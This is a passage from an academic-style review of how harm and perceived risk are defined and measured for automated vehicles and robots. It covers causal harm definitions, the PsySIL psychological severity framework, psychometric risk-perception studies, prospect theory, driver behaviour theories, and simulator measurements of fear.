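Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way 20% die, so the two treatments have the same expected loss. But treatment 1 harms no one, because the patients who die would have died without it. Half of the patients killed by treatment 2 would have survived untreated, so it harms 10% of patients. Richens and colleagues then subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is how strongly the machine should avoid causing harm. If survival counts as 1 and λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and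 treatment 2 scores 0.7.

Beckers and colleagues agree that treatment 1 is less harmful, but they put the harm at 16% for treatment 1 and 20% for treatment 2. They compare each treatment with all the alternatives, including the other treatment. Of the 20% of patients who die after treatment 1, four in five would have been cured by treatment 2, so treatment 1 harms 16%. They count everyone killed by treatment 2 as harmed by it, even those the disease would have killed anyway, because the treatment caused their deaths.

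In place of a default action they use a default utility, d, which is the level of well-being that a person could reasonably expect. If u is the utility of what happened and u′ the utility of an alternative outcome, then

harm = max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

provided that the action caused the outcome. Where several alternatives qualify, they take the largest value.

Beckers and colleagues mainly object that, on Richens and colleagues' account, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody if the default is no treatment. This is a serious problem for that default, but it is less damaging to the general approach, which also allows other defaults, such as standard clinical practice. Beckers and colleagues reply that a doctor who follows the guidelines and causes a rare allergic reaction has surely harmed the patient, even though her action was the default. Their own account handles that case, but they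 offer no general method for choosing d.

The choice of d can also reverse a decision. In another of their examples, medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery restores her to 1 but kills her with probability p. If p is 1%, surgery is clearly better on average, with an expected utility of 0.99. But if she has got used to the medication and d is 0.5, the medication causes no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.005, so a machine that only minimised harm would never recommend surgery.

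*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) applies its definition of harm to an autonomous car. The car detects a stationary vehicle 8 seconds ahead, too late to give its driver, Bob, the 10 seconds he is allowed for taking over. It steers into the safety fence and injures him, though less than a collision would have. If the only options were the fence and the collision, the car harmed Bob but did not "strictly" harm him, since the alternative was worse. Bob claims that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved round the obstacle unhurt. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle which of them is right.

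The motorway example has the same ambiguity. Suppose the car brakes at 4.5 m/s² and still hits the vehicle ahead at a closing speed of 3.5 m/s. Its braking did no harm compared with not braking, which would have led to a collision at 10 m/s. But compared with a careful driver, who would have seen the other vehicle drifting towards the lane and eased off early, the car caused an avoidable collision. The careful driver seems the better standard for a machine that drives in public, because otherwise the car gets credit for making a crash less severe when it could have prevented it.

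### A severity scale for distress

Psychologists have questionnaires that grade psychological injuries, but these only grade injuries that people already have. A designer of an automated vehicle has to estimate the severity before the vehicle is on the road. Sirgabsou and colleagues (2026) published a framework that attempts this, extending a proposal in *AV-PsySafe* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2024).

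They divide the occupant's psychological state into four components. Trust includes how risky the vehicle seems to her, and perceived control is her sense that she can influence what it does. Predictability depends on whether she can foresee its behaviour. Perceived support depends on whether it warns her, explains itself and helps her understand the situation. They count damage to any of these as a psychological loss and rate its severity by how long the effects last.

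| Rating | Duration | Typical effects | Losses with this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Short term | Faster heartbeat, adrenaline | Surprise, stress, lack of explanation |
| S2 | Medium term | Psychological strain, psychosomatic symptoms | Apprehension, loss of perceived control |
| S3 | Long term | Depression, anxiety, cardiovascular disease | Shock, loss of trust |

The ratings are not entirely consistent. Fear or anxiety gets S3 when it comes from feeling unsafe or not in control, but S2 when it comes from unpredictability.

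Severity is one of three inputs to a Psychological Safety Integrity Level, or PsySIL, which is modelled on the car industry's physical safety levels. It runs from A to D, and D requires the strictest precautions. The other inputs are exposure (E1 to E4, for how common the situation is) and controllability (C1 to C3, for how hard it is to prevent the harm or cope with it). The 2024 table gives the same result as adding the three numbers. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower gets no level.

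In this analysis, designers first list the losses and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of how the driver and the vehicle control and inform each other, identify actions that would be harmful in a given situation, and work out what might cause those actions. Harm can come from leaving out a needed action, taking an unwanted one, or acting at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time.

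Sirgabsou and colleagues demonstrate this on a car with Level 4 automation, which needs no human driver under specified conditions. At dawn, the car makes a tight turn onto a street with poor visibility. A pedestrian, pulled by a dog, steps out from between parked cars and stops short. The car could have slowed down and gone round them, but it makes an emergency stop. No one is hit, but the occupant is startled and worries that a following vehicle will hit the car from behind. The abrupt braking is rated PsySIL C, and the failure to explain it is rated B. One resulting requirement is that the vehicle must tell the driver what is happening when it brakes in an emergency.

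Level C is high for a single stop without a collision. Under the 2024 table, an effect rated S1 can reach B at most, so a C implies that the distress lasts beyond the short term. This may be true of someone who stops trusting the car, but the paper has no measurements of occupants to support it. In the 2024 paper's example, a car with a brake fault swerves from side to side on a motorway and refuses the driver's request to take over. This gets only an A because the paper rates the situation as simple to control, although the driver had just lost control.

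The framework is for the design stage and does not estimate anyone's distress during a drive. Its developers have demonstrated it on a single scenario. They acknowledge that the four components probably affect one another and that the method should be tested on other scenarios and by a panel of experts. They also expect that questionnaires and signals such as heart rate could eventually provide better evidence for the severity ratings. Even then, PsySIL would lack a probability in the sense used for collisions, because exposure describes how often the situation arises, not how often it leaves someone distressed.

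### Can fear and injury share one scale?

A PsySIL of C does not necessarily represent the same amount of harm as a C for physical safety. To put fear and injury on the same scale, someone has to decide, for example, how many frights are as bad as a broken wrist.

There is a good practical case for measuring physical and psychological harm on one scale. A car that brakes earlier and harder crashes less but frightens its passengers more often, so its designers implicitly weigh fear against injury whenever they choose a brake setting. If they write that weighting down, others can criticize it. An anxiety disorder that keeps someone off the road for two years is plainly worse than a bruise, and health economists already weigh mental and physical illness on a common scale, counting both depression and broken bones as fractions of a year of healthy life.

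Adding up very small harms can lead to a conclusion that most people refuse to accept. Beckers and colleagues discuss a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross: if a moderate headache counts as any harm at all, then some number of headaches must add up to more harm than a premature death. They suggest that a death falls disproportionately on one person, and that a measure of harm to society could add a penalty for such concentrated harm.

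Frights raise the same problem in the motorway example. Only 1.4% of merges with hard braking are followed by a collision, but nearly all of them might alarm the person in the driver's seat. The expected physical harm to her was 8.5 millionths of a death. If a fright is even 1/350 as bad as a minor injury, it outweighs that physical harm, and the car's software would mostly be managing her fear.

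Fear also differs from injury because a machine can reduce it without making anything safer. A soothing voice or a display that leaves out the nearest vehicle might calm a passenger while the risk of a crash stays the same. If the machine scored fear and injury on a single scale, lower fear could offset a higher risk of injury, a trade passengers would reject if they knew about it.

This objection is strongest for momentary fear and much weaker for lasting psychological harm, which a doctor can diagnose and a soothing display will not cure. A reasonable compromise is to rate diagnosable conditions on the same scale as injuries and measure passing fear separately, with its own limit. A designer would then have to decide how long distress must last before it counts as an injury, and the durations given for S1 to S3 are too vague to settle that.

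## What research on human risk perception tells a designer

Psychologists have spent about sixty years studying why some dangers worry people more than others, mostly with questionnaires about technologies and small bets for money. Road-safety researchers have added theories of how drivers respond to danger. Little of this work concerned automated cars and almost none concerned robots, so a designer has to judge which results apply to these machines.

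### Dread, control and unfamiliarity

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, the engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) tried to infer from people's behavior how much risk they accept. He compared the death rates of activities such as driving, flying and hunting with their economic benefits. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit, so people could accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

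These relationships depended heavily on how Starr handled the data. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted curves to Starr's figures and got a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and about 6 for involuntary risks. The involuntary curve left out natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit, and so rested on three data points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. The two curves have such different slopes that they cross, so no single ratio between voluntary and involuntary risk holds at every level of benefit. Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control, and the chance to avoid a risk altogether, affect whether people accept it. A designer can therefore treat both as relevant to acceptance, but can't rely on Starr's factor of 1,000.

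Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, not how dangerous people believed it to be. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), 76 people from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, members and their husbands, judged 30 activities and technologies that ranged from bicycles to nuclear power. Some rated the risks and others the benefits. Everyone then said how much safer each item would have to be before its risk was acceptable, and rated the risk on nine seven-point scales:

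- whether people take it voluntarily
- whether it kills at once or later
- whether the people exposed to it understand it
- whether science understands it
- whether skill or care can prevent death or serious injury
- whether it is new
- whether it kills one person at a time or many
- whether people dread it or can think about it calmly
- how likely an accident is to be fatal

Many of these ratings rose and fell together. Fischhoff and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding such patterns, to reduce the nine scales to two dimensions. Dread risk covers dangers that are catastrophic, fatal and frightening at a gut level. Unknown risk covers those that are new, involuntary, delayed and poorly understood. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of Risk*, placed 81 hazards on similar dimensions, where dread also included lack of control. Dread was the best predictor of how risky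 laypeople considered a hazard.

*What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the 1978 study online with 75 Americans and found nearly the same ranking of risks, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Nuclear power still scored higher than motor vehicles (64 against 50), although cars kill far more people. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated as greater, but the repeat didn't find this relationship, so a high risk rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone wants the risk reduced. Participants rated handguns the riskiest of all, yet on average found that risk roughly acceptable, while they wanted motor vehicles to be five to eight times safer.

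The 2013 ratings only partly support the idea that a driver will feel less safe once a machine takes over the steering. Participants rated commercial aviation as much less controllable than motor vehicles (2.7 against 4.4 out of 7) and more dreaded (4.5 against 2.6), but they also gave it a lower overall risk (34 against 50). Passengers can't steer an automated car, just as they can't steer an airliner, but the car shares the road with other drivers as an ordinary car does, and the ratings don't show which similarity will matter more. A designer also can't use them to separate the effects of control and choice, because participants generally saw voluntary risks as controllable (the correlation was 0.80 across the 30 items).

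In his 1987 article, Slovic also writes that a train crash that kills many people may cause little public alarm beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar system, such as a nuclear reactor, can alarm a whole country because people take it as a sign of worse to come. By the same logic, one strange crash could make driverless taxis seem riskier even to passengers who have never had trouble in one.

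The nine scales are a useful checklist for a designer. A stop button affects control, for example, and a display that explains why the car is braking affects how well a passenger understands the risk. But participants gave each technology a single score. The score of 50 for motor vehicles covers both a parked car and one travelling at 25 m/s, 10 m behind another, so the scales don't provide a rating for a particular manoeuvre.

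### How well do the averages describe individuals?

These questionnaire studies, called psychometric studies, usually average everyone's answers before looking for patterns. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2005) review how averaging affects the results in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions*. In data that Slovic and colleagues published in 1985, dread risk and unknown risk accounted for 50–61% of the variance across hazards in laypeople's average judgments of riskiness. The figure for experts was about 4%, because their judgments followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

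The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has long argued that averaging inflates such figures. According to *Factors in Risk Perception* (Sjöberg, 2000), the psychometric model explains only about 20% of the variance in unaveraged data. Suppose, for example, that the differences between hazards that everyone agrees on have a variance of 1, and each person's own deviations have a variance of 3. A model that captures the shared part perfectly explains 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, of the variance in individual answers. Averaging over 76 people shrinks the variance of the deviations to 3/76, or about 0.04, so the same model explains 1 / 1.04, or 96%, of the variance in the averages, even though it predicts one person's answers no better than before.

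Willis and colleagues reply that Sjöberg and other critics not only stopped averaging people's ratings but also asked a different question. Psychometric studies explain why people rate nuclear waste as riskier than bicycles, whereas the critics mostly tried to explain why Maria rates nuclear waste as riskier than Tom does. The second question is harder, and when Slovic and colleagues switched to it in their own data, the average correlation between dread and perceived risk fell from 0.68 to 0.19.

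To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the original question and analyse each person separately. Willis and colleagues found few studies that had done so. In one of them, by Kraus and Slovic, 96 people judged the riskiness of 32 unnamed hazards from descriptions of seven attributes. The attributes explained a median of 94% of the variance in the averaged judgments and 69% in individual participants' judgments, with individuals ranging from 27% to 98%. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, later separated the two effects in a study in Santiago, Chile, and found them about equally large. Sjöberg was therefore right that averaging inflates the results, but averaging accounts for only about half of the drop he emphasised.

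For an automated car, the 69% is the more encouraging figure, because the software mostly has to compare manoeuvres for the same passenger. However, two ways of changing lane differ much less than bicycles and nuclear waste do, and a model usually explains less when it compares such similar things. Predicting which passengers are more easily frightened will be harder still. *Exploring the Psychometric Paradigm* surveyed 131 residents of Norwich, who disagreed even about the characteristics of a single risk, so a designer can't assume that everyone in a car feels the same lack of control.

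Sjöberg (2006) also doubts the content of the theory. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, he argues that novelty carries little weight in perceived risk and that researchers have measured dread badly. If he is right about novelty, designers can't expect fear of automated cars to fade simply because the cars become common. He also finds that experts perceive risk much as the public does, except that they judge a risk drastically smaller when they are responsible for managing it. This is a good reason not to rely on the engineers who built a car to judge how frightening its braking is.

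### How people weigh small probabilities

The psychometric scales leave out how people respond to a stated probability. For *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had 25 graduate students choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. From the sure amount that a student found as good or bad as a gamble, they worked out how much weight the student gave to its probability. For losses, the typical choices fitted this formula:

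w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ)

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight in the decision, and δ is 0.69. If δ were 1, the weight would equal the probability.

Take the assumption that one merging vehicle in 1,000 brakes hard, so that p is 0.001.

1. Raising 0.001 to the power 0.69 gives 0.0085.
2. Raising 0.999 to the same power gives 0.9993.
3. The sum is 1.0078, and raising it to the power 1/0.69 gives 1.0114.
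4. Dividing 0.0085 by 1.0114 gives a weight of about 0.0084.

People therefore give the event more than eight times the weight its probability warrants. They overweight rarer events even more and underweight common ones.

| Event | Probability | Weight | Weight ÷ probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision in any given merge | 0.000014 | 0.00045 | 32 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes hard | 0.001 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
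| Collision after hard braking | 0.014 | 0.049 | 3.5 |
| Coin lands heads | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.9 |

A designer shouldn't use w(p) as an estimate of the probability a passenger has in mind, because she may know that the chance is 1 in 1,000 and still act as if it were 8 in 1,000. But the formula does suggest why statistics about improved safety can reassure people less than expected. If engineers halve a risk from 0.001 to 0.0005, its weight falls by only 38%.

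The lowest probability in Tversky and Kahneman's gambles was 1%, so the first two rows of the table extend the curve well beyond the data. People may not overweight probabilities that small. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that people either ignore highly unlikely events or overweight them. The buyers in Beckers and colleagues' example ignore the small chance of a crash and still want the faster car after seeing the crash figures.

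Which of the two happens can depend on how someone presents the number. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage* (1978), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein noted that an American's chance of dying on a single car trip was about 1 in 3.5 million, which is easy to dismiss. Over 40,000 trips, roughly a lifetime of driving, the chance was about 1 in 100. People who read the lifetime figures were more willing to wear a seat belt. The maker of an automated car could likewise make the same safety record look reassuring or alarming by stating the risk per trip or over a lifetime.

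### Reading about a risk and living with it

Few passengers learn the risk of a motorway merge by reading a probability. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) tested whether the way people learn the odds affects their choices. In one problem, participants chose between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Among those who read the probabilities, 64% took the certain loss. Others saw only two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before making a choice that counted. Only 28% of this group took the certain loss.

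People who read about the rare loss thus acted as if it were more likely than it was, while people who learned by trying acted as if it were less likely. One reason is that those pressing the buttons stopped early, typically after about 15 presses, or seven or eight per button. Seven presses miss a 10% event almost half the time (0.9⁷ = 0.48). Some researchers argued that such unlucky samples might explain the whole effect. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) concluded in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* that small samples are a main cause but not the only one.

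A first-time passenger in an automated car depends almost entirely on descriptions, such as news reports of crashes or a safety figure in an app, and will probably give a rare crash too much weight. A regular passenger has her own experience to draw on. If she goes through 500 merges a year and one in 1,000 involves hard braking, she has a 61% chance of experiencing no hard braking in her first year. Her chance of a collision over that year is about 0.7%, so she almost certainly hasn't had one, and she may come to treat the risk as zero. Treating it as zero is comfortable for a passenger, but it is dangerous in a Level 2 car, where the driver is supposed to watch the road.

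The 39% who do see hard braking may move the other way, at least for a while, because recent events often weigh heavily in decisions from experience. So two regular passengers who have taken the same number of trips could react quite differently to the next merge.

A car could easily record how many trips a passenger has taken and how many sudden stops she has been through, which would help distinguish a nervous newcomer from a complacent regular. These records would leave out her experience in other cars and any crash she saw on television. The laboratory results also come from experiments with small sums of money, so they indicate the likely direction of the effect on passengers but not its size.

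### Fear without calculation

*Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) argues that people respond to danger both by judging how likely and how bad the outcome is and by reacting emotionally. A passenger may jump at the sight of brake lights, for example, without weighing any probabilities. When the judgment and the emotion disagree, the emotion often drives behaviour, as when people are afraid of flying even though they know that the drive to the airport is more dangerous.

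Loewenstein and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments. Much of their case rests on evidence that feelings and judgments respond to different things. Fear increases when an outcome is vivid and close in time but is fairly insensitive to probability. In studies where volunteers waited for an electric shock, their heart rate and other bodily reactions depended on how strong they expected the shock to be and hardly at all on how likely it was, unless they knew that no shock was coming.

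In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or a chance of getting a painful shock.

| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The median price of avoiding the cash loss rose 18-fold between the two probabilities, while the median price of avoiding the shock less than doubled. The choices were hypothetical, but the contrast is large.

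If fear of a crash is like fear of a shock, better brakes may do little to calm the passenger in the motorway example. When the car detects that the road has good grip, the calculated collision probability falls from 1.4% to almost nothing, but she is still frightened by the brake lights 10 m away. A larger gap would probably calm her more than the extra braking power.

A model of perceived risk should therefore include how soon a crash would happen and how bad it would look. "Risk as feelings" gives no equation for combining these inputs. It also describes vividness as varying with a person's imagination and memories, which a car can't observe.

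### What drivers do about danger

Theories of driving cover a relevant setting, but most assume that the person who feels the danger is also driving. The best known, psychologist Gerald Wilde's *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), compares drivers to a thermostat. In this theory, each driver has a target level of risk, which depends on what she gains and loses by taking chances. If she perceives less risk than her target, she speeds up or pays less attention, and if she perceives more, she takes greater care. According to Wilde, better brakes or roads can't lower the accident rate for long unless they also change the target.

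Wilde's supporters often cite an experiment with a taxi company in Munich. Some of its taxis had anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking during hard braking, and others of the same make did not. Over three years the two groups had about the same number of accidents. Observers who rode along without telling the drivers their purpose found that drivers were less careful in the taxis with anti-lock brakes.

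In *Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data* (1986), Leonard Evans rejected the theory outright. He argued that deaths per kilometre driven had fallen greatly in the United States over several decades, and that safety measures had varied widely in their effects, some larger than engineers expected and some smaller. Wilde replied that his theory concerns accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, and that people had used safer cars to travel further and faster. The more damaging objection is that nobody can measure a driver's target level of risk independently of her behaviour, so if accidents fall after a safety measure, a defender can always say that the target must have changed.

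There is good evidence that drivers offset part of the benefit of some safety measures by driving less cautiously. Sagberg, Fosser and Sætermo (1997) observed taxi drivers on the road in Oslo for *An Investigation of Behavioural Adaptation to Airbags and Antilock Brakes Among Taxi Drivers*. Drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely than those without, but airbags made no such difference. Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working, whereas an airbag does nothing until a crash. A driver can also feel an automated car braking smoothly and well, so she may well watch the road less as the car improves. A designer should not assume the full benefit of a better system if it still depends on the driver's attention.

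In the 1970s the Finnish psychologists Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed that drivers perceive no risk most of the time. Under their zero-risk theory, drivers keep habitual safety margins, such as a certain distance from the car ahead. They perceive risk only when a margin shrinks past a threshold, and they then act to remove that risk. In Wilde's theory, by contrast, drivers constantly compare risks and may seek more.

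Ray Fuller suggested in *Towards a General Theory of Driver Behaviour* (2005) that drivers monitor how difficult driving is. Difficulty depends on the gap between what the road demands and what the driver can manage, so rain, speed and tiredness all raise it. Fuller and colleagues showed people films of roads at different speeds. As speed increased, ratings of difficulty and of how risky the drive felt rose almost in step, but estimates of how likely a crash was stayed near zero until the speed was fairly high. This suggests that the feeling of risk and the estimated chance of a crash are not interchangeable.

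Summala's zero-risk theory predicts that perceived risk stays flat and then rises suddenly, whereas Fuller's account predicts that it changes continuously with difficulty. Lewis-Evans, de Waard and Brookhuis (2010) tested this in *That's Close Enough* with 40 people who followed another vehicle in a simulator at 50 km/h, at time headways from 0.5 to 4 seconds. Ratings of risk, difficulty and effort were low or zero at long headways and began to climb noticeably at around 2 seconds. This threshold supports Summala's theory, but the ratings of risk and difficulty also rose together, as Fuller would expect.

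A car can measure headway, so designers can use this finding directly. In the motorway example, the headway at the merge is 0.4 seconds, shorter than any in the experiment, so the person in the driver's seat should feel at risk before the vehicle ahead brakes. An alarm based on time to collision would not reflect her sense of risk, because time to collision is still undefined at that moment.

The 2-second threshold comes from people who were driving. Someone in an automated car doesn't steer or brake, so she can't find those tasks difficult unless she is preparing to take over. She may accept shorter gaps because she trusts the car, or need longer ones because she can't brake. Some formulas for perceived risk in automated cars still start from Fuller's theory. Designers have even less evidence to use for a person beside a robot arm, because following another vehicle has no obvious counterpart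 there.

### How safe people want automated cars to be

Surveys about automated cars mostly ask what overall crash rate people would accept. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) gave 499 people in China scenarios with different levels of traffic risk. Some people read about self-driving vehicles and others about human-driven ones. The researchers compared the share of people who accepted each level and estimated that self-driving vehicles would have to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones for people to tolerate them equally. About half of the respondents hoped for a traffic risk around a hundred times lower than today's.

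Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, used surveys and experiments with Americans to study the reasons behind such demands. One reason is that most people consider themselves safer than the average driver, so a car that is 20% safer than average may seem less safe than their own driving. Another is algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on software even when it performs better than a person. These explanations suggest different remedies, because better information about a driver's own record might reduce her overconfidence but would not help someone who objects to software making the decision.

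People also judge a machine's accidents more harshly than a person's. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 967 American trial judges descriptions of accidents that differed only in whether a person or a computer was driving. The judges assigned more fault to the self-driving vehicle and awarded higher damages for the same injuries. Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, compared how 5,904 Americans reacted to human and machine actions in dozens of scenarios. They found that people judge machines mainly by the harm that results, but consider intention when judging humans. In a car accident scenario, participants forgave the human driver more readily.

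Both studies concern blame after people read about an accident, which isn't the same as the risk a passenger perceives during a ride. They suggest that a passenger may be less willing to excuse a self-driving car that scared her than a taxi driver who did the same thing. But Hidalgo and colleagues also found that people judged humans more harshly in some scenarios, especially those involving unfairness.

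In a 2025 survey by the American motoring organisation AAA, 61% of US drivers said they were afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 13% said they would trust one. The share who were afraid rose from 55% in 2022 to 68% in 2023, then began to fall.

The crash record looks much better than these answers might suggest. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper, covers Waymo's driverless taxis in four American cities. Compared with human drivers on similar roads, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees wrote most of the paper, and serious crashes are so rare that the 85% figure is quite uncertain. The distance is also too short to compare deaths. Human-driven vehicles in the United States are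 involved in roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, so fewer than one would be expected in 56.7 million.

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) compared about 2,100 accidents involving vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance with about 35,000 involving ordinary vehicles. The vehicles with automated driving did better in most situations, but their odds of an accident were about five times as high at dawn and dusk and twice as high in turns. The data didn't include distance driven, so they can't establish how often either kind of vehicle crashes. However, they show that an average can hide conditions in which a passenger has good reason to worry.

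An 85% reduction makes a vehicle about 6.7 times as safe (1 / 0.15). If serious-injury crashes are a fair proxy for the traffic risk in Liu and colleagues' survey, Waymo's taxis already meet the standard of four to five times as safe, but fall far short of a hundred times. Most Americans still say they are afraid. Many have never ridden in such a taxi, and a national survey covers self-driving vehicles in general, including ones with much worse records. Even so, a designer would be unwise to expect a good safety record alone to remove the fear.

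A designer can use these results to set a starting assumption for a passenger the car knows nothing about, and to decide what crash rate to aim for before launch. They don't help in choosing whether to brake now or half a second later.

### From average attitudes to one person's reaction

The person in the driver's seat of an automated car may be watching the road calmly when another vehicle merges ahead, and be frightened a third of a second after it brakes. Her opinion of automated cars, her experience, her trust in software and her sense of how controllable motor vehicles are in general have not changed in that time. These factors can help predict how strongly she will react, but not when, because the timing depends on the gap, the brake lights and whether she was looking at them.

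Small details of this kind can change what people do. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), 45 people crossed a virtual four-lane street. Some of the automated cars had external displays that told pedestrians to walk or stop, or announced what the car was doing. Pedestrians sometimes misjudged whether it was safe to cross because a car in another lane was signalling that it would yield, although the car they had to deal with was not. The "walk" and "stop" messages misled them more often than messages such as "braking". A questionnaire about attitudes to automated cars would not have revealed these mistakes. The participants were aged 20 to 28 and most worked or did research in transport, so other people might misread the signals more often.

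Psychometric studies compare whole technologies, betting experiments measure choices that people have time to consider, and safety surveys cover crash rates over years. Only the driving experiments link ratings to conditions that change from second to second, and they mostly collected those ratings after the drive. A model for the motorway merge needs ratings from people who have just experienced similar merges, along with records of the gap, speed and braking at each moment.

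## Measuring how much risk a person perceives

Researchers have measured perceived risk by asking people to rate it, and have also looked for signs of it in people's pupils, heartbeats, brain activity and use of the brake pedal. These measures often give different results, and a model fitted to an inaccurate measure will reproduce its errors.

### Rating the danger during or after an event

Asking people to rate the risk afterwards is easy and leaves them free to watch the road, but a single number has to cover the whole event. Fredrickson and Kahneman (*Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, 1993) showed people pleasant and unpleasant films of different lengths and found that length had little effect on how they rated the films afterwards.

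For a continuous rating, the person moves a slider or squeezes a pressure sensor throughout the event, and a computer records the setting many times a second. This shows how her rating changes, but she has to attend to the device as well as the road. *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour* (He, 2024) reports that participants in the 2022 simulator experiment sometimes forgot to press the sensor, and that a similar measurement on real roads missed many events.

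Neither kind of rating has a unit, so one passenger may give a 6 to the same level of fear that another rates a 3. Comparing one person's ratings of two merges is therefore more reliable than comparing two people's ratings of the same merge.

### Which signals followed the ratings in the 2022 experiment

The 25 participants sat in a stationary car cockpit in front of a curved 180-degree screen. They watched the automation handle 20 events in random order, about a minute apart. In 18 of these, a vehicle merged 5, 15 or 25 m ahead, and the traffic in front then braked at 2, 5 or 8 m/s². Participants saw each of the nine combinations twice. The other two events had hard braking without a merge. The motorway example, with a 10 m gap and braking at 5 m/s², falls between two of the combinations.

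Participants pressed a sensor on the steering wheel (the "handset") harder the more unsafe they felt, and a bar of ten lights showed them their current rating. After each event, they gave a spoken rating from 0 to 10. The researchers also recorded pupil size, heartbeat, skin conductance (which rises with sweating) and use of the brake pedal.

| Signal | What happened | Did it follow the ratings? |
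|---|---|---|
| Peak of the handset rating | Average peaks for the 20 events closely matched the average spoken ratings (correlation 0.98) | Yes |
| Brake pedal | 7 of the 25 participants braked at least once | Partly. Harder braking went with higher ratings, but most people never braked |
| Pupil diameter | It changed during most events | Only when averaged over participants, and best in the most critical event |
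| Heart rate | It rose after the events | No. The rise was not reliably larger after events that people rated as more dangerous |
| Heart rate variability (how much the time between beats varies) | It showed no significant change | No |
| Skin conductance | It was outside the sensor's range for all but two people | Unknown |

The correlation of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks. It is between averages for the whole group, which hide differences between individuals. Sjöberg made the same complaint about the psychometric studies. Participants had also just watched their own rating on the light bar, so some may have repeated that number aloud.

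Averaging across people can hide how poorly pupil size tracks one person's perceived risk. The average pupil trace of 22 people correlated strongly with the average handset rating in 18 of the 20 events. But when He compared pupil dilation with peak ratings across 397 individual events, the correlation within participants was 0.03, practically zero. A car with one passenger has only that person's signal. Pupils also react to light, so on a real road, low sun or a tunnel could easily mask the effect of a merge.

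Heart rate was no better. Across the 20 events, its average rise had a correlation of only 0.17 with average perceived risk, which could easily be due to chance. A car might use heart rate to detect that something had startled the passenger, but not to judge how badly.

For skin conductance, He cites earlier measurements by Taylor, who found that skin responses were 50 times as frequent in people driving as in people sitting quietly, but didn't vary with the traffic. Those people were controlling the car themselves, so the result may not apply to someone supervising a machine.

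Braking is the most practical of these signals because cars already record pedal use. The seven participants who braked rated risk higher and trust lower in most of the events. However, the other 18 didn't brake even in the worst event, in which the time headway fell to about 0.14 seconds. A driver who doesn't brake may be calm, or she may be frightened but still believe that the car will stop. Braking also changes the event by widening the gap that frightened the driver. Passengers in a driverless taxi may not have a brake pedal at all.

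### Brain oxygenation

Some researchers have tried to measure the reaction in the brain. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy shines light through the scalp, and a detector measures how much comes back. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs the light differently from oxygen-poor blood. When part of the brain becomes more active, it receives more oxygen-rich blood over the next few seconds, so the change in the light shows roughly where activity has increased.

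Perello-March, Burns and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Using fNIRS to Verify Trust in Highly Automated Driving*. They led participants to expect either trustworthy or untrustworthy automation, then recorded their brain activity during simulated drives. Trust was associated with less activity linked to monitoring and working memory (holding information in mind for a short time). Distrust appeared in response to particular events and was more closely tied to emotion. This difference suggests that distrust is more than a lack of trust.

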